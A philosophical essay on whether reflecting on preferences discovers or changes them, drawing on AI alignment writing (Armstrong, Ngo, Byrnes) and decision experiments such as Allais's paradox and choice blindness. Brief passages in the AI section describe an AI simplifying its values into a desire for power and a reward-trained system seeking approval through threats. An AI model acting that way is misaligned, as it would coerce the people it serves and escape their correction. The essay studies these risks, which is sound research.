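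At the edge of the map, the child can follow the compass, correct for true west, or look for adventure. Someone who keeps going west around a globe eventually comes home, which is probably not what the parent had in mind. West is still a real direction, so the child has no reason for the despair Yudkowsky warned against. But the instruction combined several aims, which led to the same choices only in the region the parent knew.

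Armstrong thinks most human preferences are strong views about the concepts in people's mental maps. When the maps stop matching the world, people try to extend the concepts to keep their views. He gives the example of a communist Croatian who had been a Yugoslav nationalist and had to decide in the 1990s which country he was loyal to.

Armstrong's view also suggests an objection to rescuing values. Many children learn that sick people deserve sympathy. An adult might later decide that "disease" is a muddled category and ask separately whether blame changes a condition and whether treatment helps. She may reach a good principle, such as not shaming people when shame doesn't help, but it is not the one she started with. If she valued sympathy for the sick for its own sake, and not just as one way to avoid harm, she has lost something. Armstrong accepts that some of these losses are worth it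 but wants people to notice them.

He later called the general problem model splintering. It happens when an agent moves from one imperfect model to another and a goal that was clear in the old model becomes unclear in the new one. Suppose a factory robot has the goal of sorting out as many "rubes" as it can, and every rube it has seen is red, smooth and shaped like a cube. It might be counting red things, smooth things or cubes, since the three counts have always agreed. Then a red cube with fur comes down the line. It is a rube by colour and shape but not by texture, and the robot's training didn't settle which feature mattered, just as the meaning of a word with open texture doesn't settle every new case.

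Armstrong suggests that an agent whose goal splinters should become more cautious or ask people what they meant. He recognises that asking helps only if they have an answer. If the factory's owners always wanted red things, only the robot's goal has splintered. If they had never thought about furry cubes either, their preference may be unsettled, and a quick answer might only hide that.

### Does a valued gear keep its value?

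A better theory can also change an agent's values without contradicting anything the agent believed. In *Value systematization*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo describes agents who start to see their old values as examples of simpler and broader ones. A person who cares about honesty, kindness and fairness might decide that they all matter because they improve people's lives. If she becomes a utilitarian, she may start telling useful lies. Ngo sees this as a trade-off between simplicity and conservatism, which means keeping one's existing values. He worries that an AI that had learned a mix of decent and undesirable values might simplify them into a desire for power.

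A reader asked why anyone would make this trade. Someone who values three things for their own sake and finds a simpler rule that generates all three can use the rule as a shortcut and keep valuing the three things. Ngo answered that a broader theory can change the things themselves. Before Darwin, people had a vague idea, mixed up with their theology, that animals were well fitted to their surroundings. They learned from his theory that this idea had never been clear.

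In the reader's simpler example, someone studying a huge machine wants one of its gears to turn once a minute. Later she learns what the whole machine does. The reader saw no reason for her to want anything different, because she had already understood the gear correctly.

Ngo gives several examples involving a person who cares about a particular gear. As the gear wears down and she replaces parts of it, she has to decide what counts as the same gear. If she learns about relativity, she will find that the length of a minute depends on who is measuring. She may also realise that she had cared about whichever gear drives the piston and had been watching the wrong one.

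The reader replied that mixing up two gears is an ordinary mistake, like having the wrong number for a friend's bank account. Correcting the number before sending money doesn't change whom you want to pay. Ngo then described a change that involves no mistake. She was watching the right gear all along, but once she understands the machine, she stops caring about that piece of metal and cares about whatever drives the piston. This might be simpler for her, especially if the gear constantly exchanges atoms with its surroundings and has no clear boundary. The reader suspected that she would only be finding out what she had valued from the start.

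By the end, they disagreed less than it might seem. Ngo accepted that a value will not change if the agent understands its object accurately and the value doesn't conflict with anything else she values. But few human values meet those conditions. A gear is a simple object with a measurable speed, while "happiness" and "fairness" are more like the old idea of fitness. Like Colthurst's robot, an agent whose concept has stopped making sense still has to decide how much to value simplicity.

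### Freezing a desire while its concept moves

The AI researcher Steven Byrnes, in work he was still revising in 2026, asks how far designers should leave such decisions to a machine. He considers a brain-like AI, not yet built, that has two learning processes. One improves its picture of the world, as when someone learns that Kampala is the capital of Uganda. The other adjusts what it wants, as when someone enjoys a new activity and wants to do it again. This second process gradually sculpts the system's desires to fit a reward function its designers wrote.

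If this goes on for too long, the desires may also fit the reward function's mistakes. A system rewarded for approval might learn to want approval by any means, including threats. An obvious remedy is to stop the process early. Designers might find the system's concept of human flourishing, make the system desire flourishing very strongly, and prevent later learning from weakening that desire. Byrnes once proposed a plan like this but has become more pessimistic about it.

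His main worry is that even if a desire is frozen, the concept it refers to can still change. A concept like "flourishing" or "helpfulness" is a loose bundle of associations that changes as the system learns. Eventually the system will meet a case that fits only some of the associations. For example, it may be unclear whether talking an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of his faith would be helping him. Future technology could produce much stranger cases.

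A person who found that one of her values rested on a muddled concept would think it over and keep consulting her social instincts. A machine without those instincts might settle on an answer almost at random, or dislike every option and do nothing. It might also discard the concept, as a good scientist would, and build better ones that it doesn't care about. This would be an ontological crisis in which the value is lost.

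Byrnes thinks people underestimate the danger because they use "human flourishing" largely as a synonym for "good". When they ask whether some strange future would count as flourishing, they draw on their whole moral sense, so the concept seems to extend well to new cases. The machine would have the concept without that moral sense.

Some readers replied that language models already judge unfamiliar moral cases quite well, using what they have learned from human writing. Byrnes answers that the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it, so most of these cases are more familiar than they look. He also expects later systems to depend less on imitating people. One reader doubted that humans do much better, since ancient Egyptians might be appalled that nobody worships Ra, and it isn't clear whether they would change their minds with enough thought.

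Other researchers hope to give machines desires based on concepts too precise to drift. Byrnes doesn't rule this out, but the concept would have to stay precise in every future the machine could bring about, be safe for a powerful agent to pursue single-mindedly, and still be useful for protecting society from other machines. He knows of no concept that meets all these conditions.

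## When reflection finds a disliked feature, has the value been discovered or changed?

Anna dislikes a world in which a drug makes everyone happy, but her concepts are not confused. People in that world would be happy, so her phrase "everyone is happy" would describe it correctly.

Afterwards she might say that she never wanted that kind of happiness, or that she used to want everyone to be happy and now wants something more demanding. Her friend, who saw the whole thing happen, still might not know which is true.

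### The steps of a revision

Anna first approves of a general description. Then she hears a more detailed one, in which somebody puts a drug in the water and everyone who drinks it feels content whatever happens to them. She dislikes this and tries to work out why. She can then amend what she says she wants, overrule her reaction or leave the matter open.

*Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, an essay by Yudkowsky, recounts his exchange with the futurist Greg Stock, who had predicted that pills would one day simulate the joy of scientific discovery. Yudkowsky told him that such pills were probably possible but that he wouldn't take them. Stock said they would be much more fun than doing the science. Yudkowsky answered that in that case he would make sure never to take them.

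In the essay he looks for the source of his refusal by varying the example. A screensaver making beautiful pictures in a locked room seems worthless to him, so somebody's experience has to be part of what he values in art. But he also wouldn't enter a simulated world of mindless companions, even if he could take a pill to forget it was simulated, so his objection isn't just to the discomfort of knowing. He concludes that a discovery has its full value only if it is real and someone enjoys it.

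Some readers who were wary of the pill gave other reasons. One doubted that it would work, because his mind would look for the achievement and find nothing. Another said that letting chemicals change his thoughts would be a kind of suicide. The same reluctance can come from a doubt about the facts, a love of real discovery or an attachment to one's own mind, and a person may not know which of these is causing hers.

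Anna can also vary her example. Suppose her friend says that the substance is a mineral that has always been in the local springs, and Anna stops minding. She may have been bothered only by the word "drug", or she may have objected to the person who dosed everybody without asking, since the new version removes him too. To find out, she needs another version in which every resident chooses to take the drug.

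Doubts about facts are the easiest source to deal with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) repeats an example from Lang and van der Torre, in which someone wants to eat the sushi on a plate until he learns it contains old fish. He needn't have changed his mind about what makes a good meal. If Anna's only worry was that the drug would damage people's livers, she could drop her objection once she learned it was harmless.

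Suppose instead that Anna wants people's feelings to respond to what happens to them, and is appalled that a drugged widow would feel content at her husband's funeral. The encyclopedia describes models in which an agent's ranking of options comes from a list of priorities. The agent can add a new priority above the old ones, below them, or without ranking it against them. These options match Anna's three choices.

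| Where Anna puts "feelings respond to events" | How she ranks the drugged world and the present one |
|---|---|
| Above "everyone is happy" | The present world is better |
| Below "everyone is happy" | The drugged world is better |
| Beside it, with no order | She has no ranking |

A world where people are happy because their lives go well ranks above the other two, wherever she places the new priority. She needs to order the two priorities only for cases where they conflict. The model cannot show whether she has just acquired the new priority or had it all along without noticing.

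### Correct answers and given answers

In the discussion under *The utility curve of the human population*, Nesov defended his distinction between the correct answers to questions about a person's values and the answers the person gives. On this reading, Anna's approval of every happy world was a wrong answer to a question about her own values, which reflection has corrected.

Nesov describes two ways such errors can arise. Anna would really have to compare complete strategies for dealing with whatever might happen, which are too large for anyone to take in. A question in English, such as "Do you want everyone to be happy?", replaces these strategies with something simpler and loses detail. She can then also answer the simpler question wrongly. Nesov calls the result noise, and says that finding noise in a signal is no reason to define the signal as including it.

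Nesov's opponent replied that "whims are all we can observe". He said human preferences look like a network of arrows between possible histories, with some arrows missing and others running in circles. Suppose Anna prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. She can make her preferences consistent by reversing any one of the three arrows, which gives the ranking A-B-C, B-C-A, or C-A-B, depending on the arrow. The opponent saw no obvious standard way to choose. He asked whether Nesov also believed in an ideal market price that real trading distorts. Nesov said he didn't understand market prices well enough to use the comparison.

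Nesov's best argument is that people recognise their own errors. He said that when he realises he has made one, he would rather his mistaken answer did not count as correct by definition. This fits many ordinary revisions. Suppose a man says that killing is never acceptable, a friend asks about self-defence, and he makes an exception for it. He probably made the first claim without thinking of self-defence, and it would be odd to say that his values changed during the conversation.

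It is much harder to show that every revision is like this. Someone might reflect at length and find that his preferences are still circular. A defender of Nesov's reading could say that this person hasn't reflected enough, but would then have to say how much is enough. Otherwise no outcome could count against the claim that a consistent preference was there from the start.

Watching Anna's behaviour for longer might not help either. *Bias in rationality is much worse than noise* points out that simplicity does not single out one account of what a person prefers. Suppose Anna refuses the drug whenever anyone offers it. She may value feelings that respond to events and act sensibly on that value, or she may value drugged contentment and always do the opposite of what she values. Both accounts predict the same refusals, and the second is hardly more complicated. According to the essay, a little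 random error would be manageable. But human errors follow patterns, and someone who sees only the behaviour can mistake a pattern of errors for a preference.

Nesov did not claim to have a method for finding the correct answers. His distinction shows what it would mean for Anna to have been wrong about her values, but not whether she was wrong.

### Arguments that change what people prefer

In another exchange with Nesov, Wei Dai said that people don't have well-defined preferences, and that arguments can change the preferences they think they have. He still wanted to hear the arguments, because it made little sense to him to fill in the vague parts at random or declare himself indifferent instead.

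Nesov answered that listening involves a trade-off. If Anna responds to an argument irrationally, the argument changes her preference, which is bad by the standard of the original one. But if she refuses to listen, she may never understand her preference well enough to act on it. By listening, she comes to understand some preference close to her original. Nesov thus concedes part of Wei Dai's point, since a preference close to the original may still differ from it about the drug.

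In general, though, Nesov compared arguments to proofs, which show what a fixed preference implies without changing it. Another participant objected that people's preferences aren't separate from the rest of their minds in the way a designed agent's might be. He said hunger and tiredness affected what he decided when he thought about morality. If Anna rejects the drug before lunch and accepts it afterwards because she is no longer hungry, her change of mind doesn't show what her preference implied all along.

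The dispute also came up in the comments on *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges the Is-Ought*. One reader cited decision theory's distinction between expected utility, which changes as an agent learns, and actual utility, which doesn't. In these terms, Anna's expected utility for universal happiness fell when she heard about the drug, while her actual utility for the drugged world stayed the same. Someone replied that this only replaces fixed values with a fixed utility function, and demanded to see the first reader's utility function from before birth. The reply seems fair, since Anna's doubt about the drug, unlike her doubt about the digit of pi, is about how much she values the outcome.

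Some arguments probably reveal a person's values, and others probably change them. An argument that starts from things Anna already accepts, and shows what follows from them, is like a proof. A speaker who makes a widow's grief vivid may remind Anna of something she has always cared about, or may just catch her in a receptive mood. Wei Dai's objection shows that Anna could have changed her mind without discovering anything. To show that she did, he would need evidence that an equally sound argument could have led her to the opposite view.

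### Making a vague end more specific

Two philosophers of practical reasoning, David Wiggins and Henry Richardson, describe reflection in a way that doesn't require Anna to have had a complete answer in advance. Wiggins argued in the 1970s that deliberation is often a search for what would count as achieving an end. For example, someone who wants an interesting holiday may have plenty of money and a free choice of trains, but she still has to decide what an interesting holiday would be for her, and she can't learn that from information about trains.

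Richardson later set conditions for when a new statement of an end specifies the old one. Anything that satisfies the new statement must also satisfy the old one. The new statement must also add a qualification, such as how, when or by whom, that is relevant to the original end. "Everyone is happy, and their happiness responds to their lives" meets these conditions as a version of Anna's phrase. "Everyone is happy or free" does not, because it allows worlds where people are free but miserable. "Everyone faces reality" also fails, because it drops happiness.

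Specification can therefore change what Anna endorses while keeping it clearly connected to what she endorsed before. It explains why she might feel that she has learned something about happiness even if nothing in her had settled the question beforehand.

But "everyone is happy, with the help of a drug if necessary" also specifies Anna's phrase. Richardson answers that a good specification makes a person's ends fit together and support one another. If Anna also wants people to mourn their dead and to notice when their friends are in trouble, the drug fits badly with her other ends. If two specifications fit equally well, coherence gives her no reason to prefer one.

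Specifying the end also doesn't show that the drugged world is worse than the present one, though Anna may think it does. It rules out the drugged world as one that would satisfy her, but the present world doesn't satisfy her either. To rank the drugged world lower, she needs some further value that it violates.

### Judgements against a normal background

Anna might have approved of universal happiness without having a view on drugs. Armstrong's *Partial preferences and models* treats a preference as a judgement about a few things, made on the assumption that everything else is roughly normal. When Armstrong decides whether to walk or run home, he might consider how tired he is and whether he will be late. He can ignore Sweden's national income and the position of the space probe Voyager 2, unless the probe is about to hit him.

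In the formal version, a world's description has two parts, a foreground y and a background z. To prefer y₁ to y₂ is to judge that y₁ combined with z makes a better world than y₂ combined with z, for every z in a set Z of normal backgrounds. The preference implies nothing about backgrounds outside Z.

Let y₁ be "everyone is happy" and y₂ "people are as happy as they are now", and suppose Z contains only worlds in which people's feelings have ordinary causes. The drugged world then lies outside Z. When Anna rejects it, she contradicts none of her earlier preferences, so her old preference contained no error, but it did not imply her new judgment either. Armstrong admits that people's background assumptions are implicit, incomplete and often wrong. He later replaced this model with a more general kind of ordering, which he thought was a less intuitive picture of how people think.

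A reader asked Armstrong whether his one-step hypotheticals, the short imagined interventions that lead a person to judge a new case, reveal hidden preferences or force a choice. The reader worried that he might give a random answer about the rights of a newly discovered tribe of Neanderthals and then invent reasons for it. Armstrong said he expected a bit of both. People's answers would vary with the wording and timing, more so for strange questions than for familiar ones, but they would not be completely random. Later rationalisation did not trouble him, because nobody would actually carry out all these interventions. It is more of a problem for Anna, who did have the conversation with her friend.

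The two possibilities can mix. Suppose nine out of ten such conversations would lead Anna to reject a drug secretly added to the water, however her friend described it, and half would lead her to accept a drug that people choose to take. She probably already had a preference about the secret drug, while the conversation about the voluntary one may have forced her to choose. But if she accepted the voluntary drug whenever her friend mentioned illness and rejected it otherwise, she may have been distinguishing treatment from escape without knowing it.

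In *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, Armstrong aims for a good enough resolution of a person's conflicting values. The result should not be disastrous by the person's current values, and a strong value should have a strong influence unless the person's other values strongly oppose it. Armstrong has since described his approach to AI as having a machine construct reasonable extensions of human values, whereas the earlier aim was to match people's actual but idealised values. Several extensions of Anna's values might be reasonable. One might allow voluntary drugs and another forbid them, and whoever picked one would be making a choice that Anna had not made.

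### Rules for revising a ranking

Logicians have studied how someone should adjust a ranking after accepting a judgement that conflicts with it. Haret and Wallner (2021), in *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences*, adapt Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson's theory of belief revision to preferences. They assume that the agent must accept the new judgement and wants to keep as much of the old ranking as possible.

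Suppose Anna used to rank worlds by happiness alone, with the drugged world first, a world with shorter working hours second, and the present world third. She now accepts that the present world is better than the drugged one. If she added this judgement and kept all the others, her preferences would run in a circle. In Haret and Wallner's procedure, she starts with the new judgement and whatever does not conflict with it, then restores her other direct comparisons, beginning with the firmest. She leaves out any that would complete a circle, and if two equally firm comparisons cannot both fit, she drops both.

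| Which old comparison is firmer | Revised ranking |
|---|---|
| Shorter hours over the present world | Shorter hours, present, drugged |
| The drugged world over shorter hours | Present, drugged, shorter hours |
| Neither | Present above drugged, no view on shorter hours |

Consistency alone does not favour the first result, though most people would expect it. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson doubts that firmness is the right guide. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, an agent can accommodate a new comparison by moving either option. Anna can move the drugged world down or the present world up. Hansson proposes staying as close as possible to the original ranking, but on a simple count this doesn't decide Anna's case, because both moves reverse two of her three original comparisons.

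Haret and Wallner prove that when an agent's revisions meet certain coherence conditions, they look as if the agent had followed a ranking of the old comparisons. If Anna already held some comparisons more firmly than others, the rest of her revision was settled once she had accepted her verdict on the drug. But the theorem shows only that such a ranking would fit her choices, and she might have made the ranking up as she went along. Haret and Wallner also deliberately set aside where new judgements such as her verdict come from, so their procedure begins after the step that Nesov and Wei Dai disagree about.

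The procedure does help determine whether the order of reflection can affect the result. Suppose Anna ranks four projects for her town in the order park, library, choir, clinic. She is surest that the park beats the library, less sure that the library beats the choir, and least sure that the choir beats the clinic. One good argument then convinces her that the clinic beats the park, and another that the choir beats the park.

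| How she hears the arguments | Final ranking |
|---|---|
| Both together | Choir, clinic, park, library |
| The choir argument first | Choir, clinic, park, library |
| The clinic argument first | Clinic, choir, park, library |

If Anna hears about the clinic first, she avoids a circle by dropping her weakest comparison, that the choir beats the clinic. The choir argument then makes her drop the comparison of the library with the choir. She no longer has a reason to give up the weakest comparison, but the procedure does not restore it. Haret and Wallner attribute this to a lack of coordination, in which one of the two new judgements rules out a combination of old ones that the other would have allowed. So even an agent with a fixed rule and fixed degrees of firmness can reach different rankings, depending on which argument she hears first. Anna could fix this by going back to her original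 four-part ranking and revising it again with both arguments in mind.

### Three tests

Anna could reject the drug under Nesov's reading, Wei Dai's reading, specification or Armstrong's mixed view. We therefore can't tell from her verdict which of them is right, but their other predictions differ.

| Reading | Different orders of reflection | Her view of her earlier approval | Conflict with an earlier value |
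|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection removed an error | Agree, apart from mistakes | It was wrong | Likely, though she may have missed it |
| An argument changed her preference | May disagree | She may call it wrong or merely outgrown | Not needed |
| She specified a vague end | Agree as far as her other ends constrain her | It was too vague | Usually |
| Partly revealed, partly forced | Agree about some versions of the drug | Depends on the version | For some versions |

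One test is whether reflecting in different orders leads to the same verdict. The example of the town projects shows that Anna should be allowed to revisit her earlier steps, and that only differences that remain afterward count for much. Nobody can run the test on her properly, because she cannot hear the story for the first time twice. Her friends can at least see whether later conversations that start from different points bring her back to the same verdict.

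Even if people converged on the same values after reflection, that would not prove they had discovered those values. Any course of reflection that ended with a dose of the drug might lead people to approve of the drugged world, wherever they began. A shared upbringing could have a similar but milder effect. In a separate debate, Nesov compared learning about values to learning about facts, since in both cases people can expect to look back and see how they could have done better. His critic denied that careful thinkers all move towards one set of principles. A third participant thought it too early to say, since we have no mature alien civilisations to compare with our own.

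A second test is whether Anna regards her earlier judgement as a mistake. People often don't when their values change. Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021) describes someone who once valued a life of action more than the life of the mind and now values the life of the mind more. She need not think her younger self was wrong. If Anna says "I forgot that people could be happy in that way", she is reporting an oversight. But converts to many causes say they used to be blind, including people who convert in opposite directions. Anna's claim is more convincing if she can name what she overlooked, and if her earlier self would have agreed that it mattered.

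The third test is whether the disliked feature conflicts with something Anna already valued. Evidence for this can predate the conversation, which makes it harder for her to invent afterwards. Suppose she refused sedatives after her mother's funeral because she wanted to feel the loss, and was furious when a nursing home drugged her uncle without telling him. Then she already cared about feelings that respond to events, and about consent. Such a conflict could explain her reaction, but it doesn't show how much weight she gave to either concern.

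The tests mostly give the same result for the drug in the water. Secretly drugging a whole population is a larger version of what the nursing home did. If Anna rejects it no matter who tells the story, and says she had only been thinking of ordinary happiness, then her objection was probably settled before her friend spoke. In that case, she has discovered something about her values, which her phrase had summarized badly.

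The case is harder if everyone freely chooses the drug, because then nobody's consent is violated. Her refusal of sedatives counts against the drug, but suppose she is also glad that her brother takes antidepressants, which let him enjoy his children again. If stories about funerals lead her to reject the drug, stories about depression lead her to accept it, and considering both leaves her with whichever view she started with, then her earlier values probably didn't settle the case. Whatever she decides will then add to those values.

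Even in the case of the secret drug, Anna's past accounts for only part of her verdict. It shows that she would condemn whoever put the drug in the water, but not that she would rather keep the present world, with its hunger and untreated pain, than accept a drugged one. She has never had to weigh so large a wrong against so large a benefit. If she now says that the present world is better, she may well be deciding it for the first time.

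## What happens when people or language models reconsider their preferences?

Experimenters can't rerun Anna's conversation with her friend, but they can ask many people to reconsider the same choices and count what they decide. Most have used gambles for small sums, because it is easy to tell exactly when two choices between gambles conflict. If people's revisions bring out preferences they already had, the results favour discovery. If the revisions depend on which argument people happen to read or how the experimenter asks, the results favour construction, meaning that people form the preference while answering.

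### Savage changes his mind

The best-known revision of this kind began over lunch in Paris in May 1952. The statistician Leonard Savage had come to a conference to present his theory of rational choice. The French economist Maurice Allais, who thought the theory was wrong, asked him to make two imaginary choices between gambles. Each gamble is like drawing one of 100 numbered tickets, with prizes in dollars.

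| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| 2 | 0 | 2,500,000 | 500,000 |
| 3 | 500,000 | 500,000 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 2,500,000 | 0 |

Savage preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, as many people do. A guaranteed fortune seems too good to risk, but when most of the tickets pay nothing anyway, the larger prize seems worth a slightly lower chance of winning.

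Together the two preferences break an axiom of Savage's own theory. He justified it by the sure-thing principle, which holds that a choice between two gambles should not depend on the cases in which both pay the same. Tickets 12 to 100 are such cases in both choices. Without them, Gamble 1 is identical to Gamble 3, and Gamble 2 to Gamble 4. In terms of expected utility, preferring Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 means that

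0.11 × u(500,000) > 0.10 × u(2,500,000) + 0.01 × u(0)

and preferring Gamble 3 to Gamble 4 means exactly the same.

After looking at the gambles in this way, Savage decided that he preferred Gamble 3 to Gamble 4 after all, and wrote that he had "corrected an error". Allais had given only the chance of winning each prize, so the tickets describe the gambles in finer detail. They make it easier to see that the two choices involve the same question, without adding any information about the prizes or the odds.

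This looks like discovery, since Savage had worked out a consequence of something he already accepted. But he could have resolved the conflict by reversing his first preference instead, or by giving up the axiom, which he had a motive to keep because he was defending a theory that relied on it. He also admitted that his original choices still attracted him.

Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, reconstruct Savage's reasoning step by step and find it coherent. They note that he came to obey the axiom by thinking about the gambles themselves, not by starting from the belief that rationality requires people to obey it.

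However, they deny that his example supports a common assumption in behavioural economics, that people have consistent underlying preferences but choose badly because of psychological interference. Economists who want to steer people away from such errors have to identify which of two conflicting choices was the error by finding a fault in how the person arrived at it. Dietrich and colleagues point out that the conflict alone doesn't reveal such a fault.

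### Arguments for both sides

In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether other people would follow Savage. Their 29 subjects made a pair of choices like his, read an argument for choosing differently, and chose again. Afterwards, the most common pattern was still to break the principle. But the sample was small, and the subjects had no money at stake.

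Almost fifty years later, experimenters at the University of Osnabrück repeated the test with 147 people, who earned an average of about €13. The subjects made 30 choices, including one pair like Savage's, and knew that any choice might determine their pay. The experimenters then showed them that pair again. Subjects who had broken the sure-thing principle read Savage's case for following it, and those who had followed it read Allais's case for breaking it. Everyone then made the two choices again.

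| First choices | Argument they read | Followed the principle afterwards | Broke it afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the principle (87 people) | Allais's | 54 | 33 |
| Broke the principle (60 people) | Savage's | 32 | 28 |

Before reading the arguments, 87 people followed the principle, and 86 did afterwards. But the arguments changed how people broke it. At first, about as many people took the risk only in the first choice as took it only in the second, as Savage originally had. Afterwards, 50 people took it only in the second, and only 11 took it only in the first, a pattern neither argument supported.

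These results count against the idea that reflection leads everyone to the sure-thing principle. They are weaker evidence on whether subjects discovered their preferences or constructed them. Many subjects moved towards the view in whichever argument they read, as they would if the argument had formed their preference. But perhaps some of them had cared about certainty all along and others had not, and the arguments helped them notice. To separate these explanations, the experimenters would have had to assign the arguments at random, but a subject's first choices determined which argument she read.

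Some of the switching may also have been noise. People often answer differently when asked the same question twice, and no group in this experiment chose again without reading an argument.

Subjects may also have switched to please the experimenters. Savage's argument persuaded 53 per cent of its readers and Allais's persuaded 36 per cent, so subjects were not all simply obeying whatever they read, though some may have been. In a related experiment, reading both arguments instead of only the one against their choice made no detectable difference to how often subjects switched.

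### Rules that people want to follow

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked people which rules they wanted their choices to follow, and later showed them where they had broken those rules, without giving them any arguments.

The main experiment had 110 subjects, most of them undergraduates at Ohio State University. To make subjects take the question about rules seriously, the experimenters let them accept rules that could then determine their choices. Suppose a subject accepted transitivity and then chose lottery A over B and B over C. If that rule was selected for payment, she would automatically get A rather than C. If she had rejected the rule, she would choose between A and C herself. Subjects had to decide whether to accept each rule without seeing the lotteries, which appeared only as coloured circles. On average, about 85 per cent of subjects accepted each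 of the six standard rules.

Subjects then made 33 choices between actual lotteries. The experimenters had picked these choices because people in earlier studies often broke the rules on them. Accepting a rule had no detectable effect on how often subjects broke it. Those who had accepted a rule broke it 30 per cent of the time, and those who had turned it down broke it 24 per cent.

Finally, the subjects saw each conflict between a rule they had accepted and the choices they had made. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave things as they were. The table shows what they did, as a percentage of the conflicts for each rule. In the remaining few per cent of conflicts, they made some other combination of changes.

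| Rule | What it asks | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Choose the same way when the same pair returns | 79 | 0 | 13 |
| Irrelevant alternatives | Keep your favourite when another option disappears | 78 | 2 | 19 |
| Transitivity | If A beats B and B beats C, choose A over C | 66 | 5 | 17 |
| Branch independence | Ignore a change in a part that both lotteries share | 55 | 0 | 41 |
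| Independence | Keep your preference when both lotteries are mixed with the same third one | 34 | 16 | 47 |
| Dominance | Choose the lottery with better chances of beating every amount | 29 | 21 | 49 |
| All 468 conflicts | | 47 | 13 | 37 |

When subjects removed a conflict, they usually kept the rule and changed their choices. They were least likely to do so for independence and dominance, which both involve mixing lotteries. Nielsen and Rehbeck cannot say whether subjects cared less about these rules or found it harder to see how they had broken them.

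Independence is closely related to Savage's principle. Subjects in Ohio sided with independence about twice as often as they gave it up, while in Osnabrück overall support for Savage's principle didn't change. One possible reason for the difference is that many people in Osnabrück read an argument for breaking the principle, and nobody in Ohio did.

People might also accept a rule just because an experimenter offers it, so the experimenters offered the reverse of each rule as well. The reverse of transitivity, for example, says that if A beats B and B beats C, then C should beat A. Only about 10 per cent of subjects accepted these reversed rules. Those who accepted one and then broke it were more likely to drop it (35 per cent of conflicts) than to change their choices to fit it (20 per cent).

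Still, when subjects resolved a conflict with a perverse rule in one of these two ways, they sided with the rule more than a third of the time. So some of the revisions in favour of the standard rules probably came from a willingness to go along with any rule.

This problem was worse in an online version with 500 participants, which tested only independence and its reverse. When people accepted independence but made choices that violated it, they changed their choices to fit the rule in 31 per cent of conflicts and dropped the rule in 24 per cent. For the reverse rule, the figures were 31 and 22 per cent. Online participants were therefore about as likely to change their choices to fit a deliberately unattractive rule as to fit independence. They may not have been paying attention, but if so, their revisions are poor evidence of what they had valued all along.

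The online participants also took a test of cognitive reflection, made up of questions whose intuitive answers tend to be wrong. Those who scored below average changed their choices to fit independence about twice as often as they dropped it, while those who scored above average did each about equally often. This is only a correlation, but it doesn't suggest that more reflective people are more likely to favor independence.

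The laboratory results do favour discovery for the simplest rules, because the subjects had accepted transitivity before they saw that they had broken it. But Nielsen and Rehbeck assume that the revised choices express people's preferences better than the original ones, because people make them with more information. Someone who thinks that people construct their preferences would dispute this. One participant wrote that the choices that broke the rule had been the hardest to make, and that all of them had gone back to what the rule would pick. This person may have had no settled preference between those lotteries and used the rule to form one.

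Most subjects who resolved a conflict kept the general rule and gave up their verdicts on particular cases. Anna did the opposite, keeping her verdict on a particular case, the hidden manager, and giving up a general description. The stakes may explain the difference, since it is much easier to give up a choice between two lotteries worth a few dollars than to accept a managed world in order to keep a description.

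The conflicts that subjects left unresolved are also hard to interpret. Some subjects may have seen nothing wrong with them, but tiredness probably played a part. In a version of the experiment where turning down a rule cost a dollar, subjects left 33 per cent of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity and 65 per cent at the last. In the main experiment the rise was smaller, from 31 to 40 per cent, and could have been due to chance.

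### Two questions, two rankings

People can also rank the same options differently when asked in different ways, even if no one asks them to reconsider. In *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, Slovic and Lichtenstein report three experiments in which people chose between two bets and later named a price for each bet separately. One bet in each pair gave a better chance of winning, and the other offered a larger prize. A pair might be a nine-in-ten chance of $4 and a one-in-ten chance of $40. People who chose the bet with the better chance of winning often put a higher price on the other one.

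Slovic and Lichtenstein's explanation is that people who name a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it, so the size of the prize may count for more than it does in a direct choice. If people answered both questions from one stored ranking, their answers should agree, so the results give some support to the idea that people construct their preferences when asked. But someone could have a definite preference between the bets and still be bad at putting prices on them, and the experiments were not designed to find out which answer people would stand by.

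The psychologist Christopher Hsee found similar reversals that depend on whether people see the options side by side. In his best-known example, one second-hand music dictionary has 10,000 entries and looks new, and another has 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered more if it was the one that looked new, while people who saw both offered more for the one with more entries. Hsee's explanation is that hardly anyone knows whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone who sees both can tell that 20,000 is more.

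This is what happened to Bob, who supported a longer sentence for the smaller theft until someone showed him both sentences together. The dictionary comparison also seems a fair case of discovery, because people presumably want a dictionary that contains the words they look up, and seeing both dictionaries helped them understand what the number of entries meant. But comparisons can mislead. A buyer takes only one dictionary home, and there she may notice its torn cover every day and never think about the entries the other one lacks. Also, the people who judged the dictionaries together weren't the ones who judged them separately, so the experiment doesn't show anybody revising a preference.

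Hsee's subjects had the same facts in both conditions, so his studies show that a detail can start to matter when people become able to judge it. This is different from learning a new detail or drawing a new distinction.

### Defending a choice one did not make

Experiments on choice blindness give a reason to be careful with Anna's own account of what she had overlooked.

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues in Sweden showed people pairs of photographs and asked them to point to the more attractive face. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons, but on some trials used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead. People missed most of the swaps and explained why they preferred a face they had just turned down. Some mentioned features, such as earrings, that only the substituted face had.

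The researchers later used a similar trick in a moral survey. The page reversed some of the statements people had just rated, and many participants argued for the opposite of the view they had marked. In another experiment with faces, people chose again between the same pairs and tended to favour the faces they had been misled into thinking they had picked.

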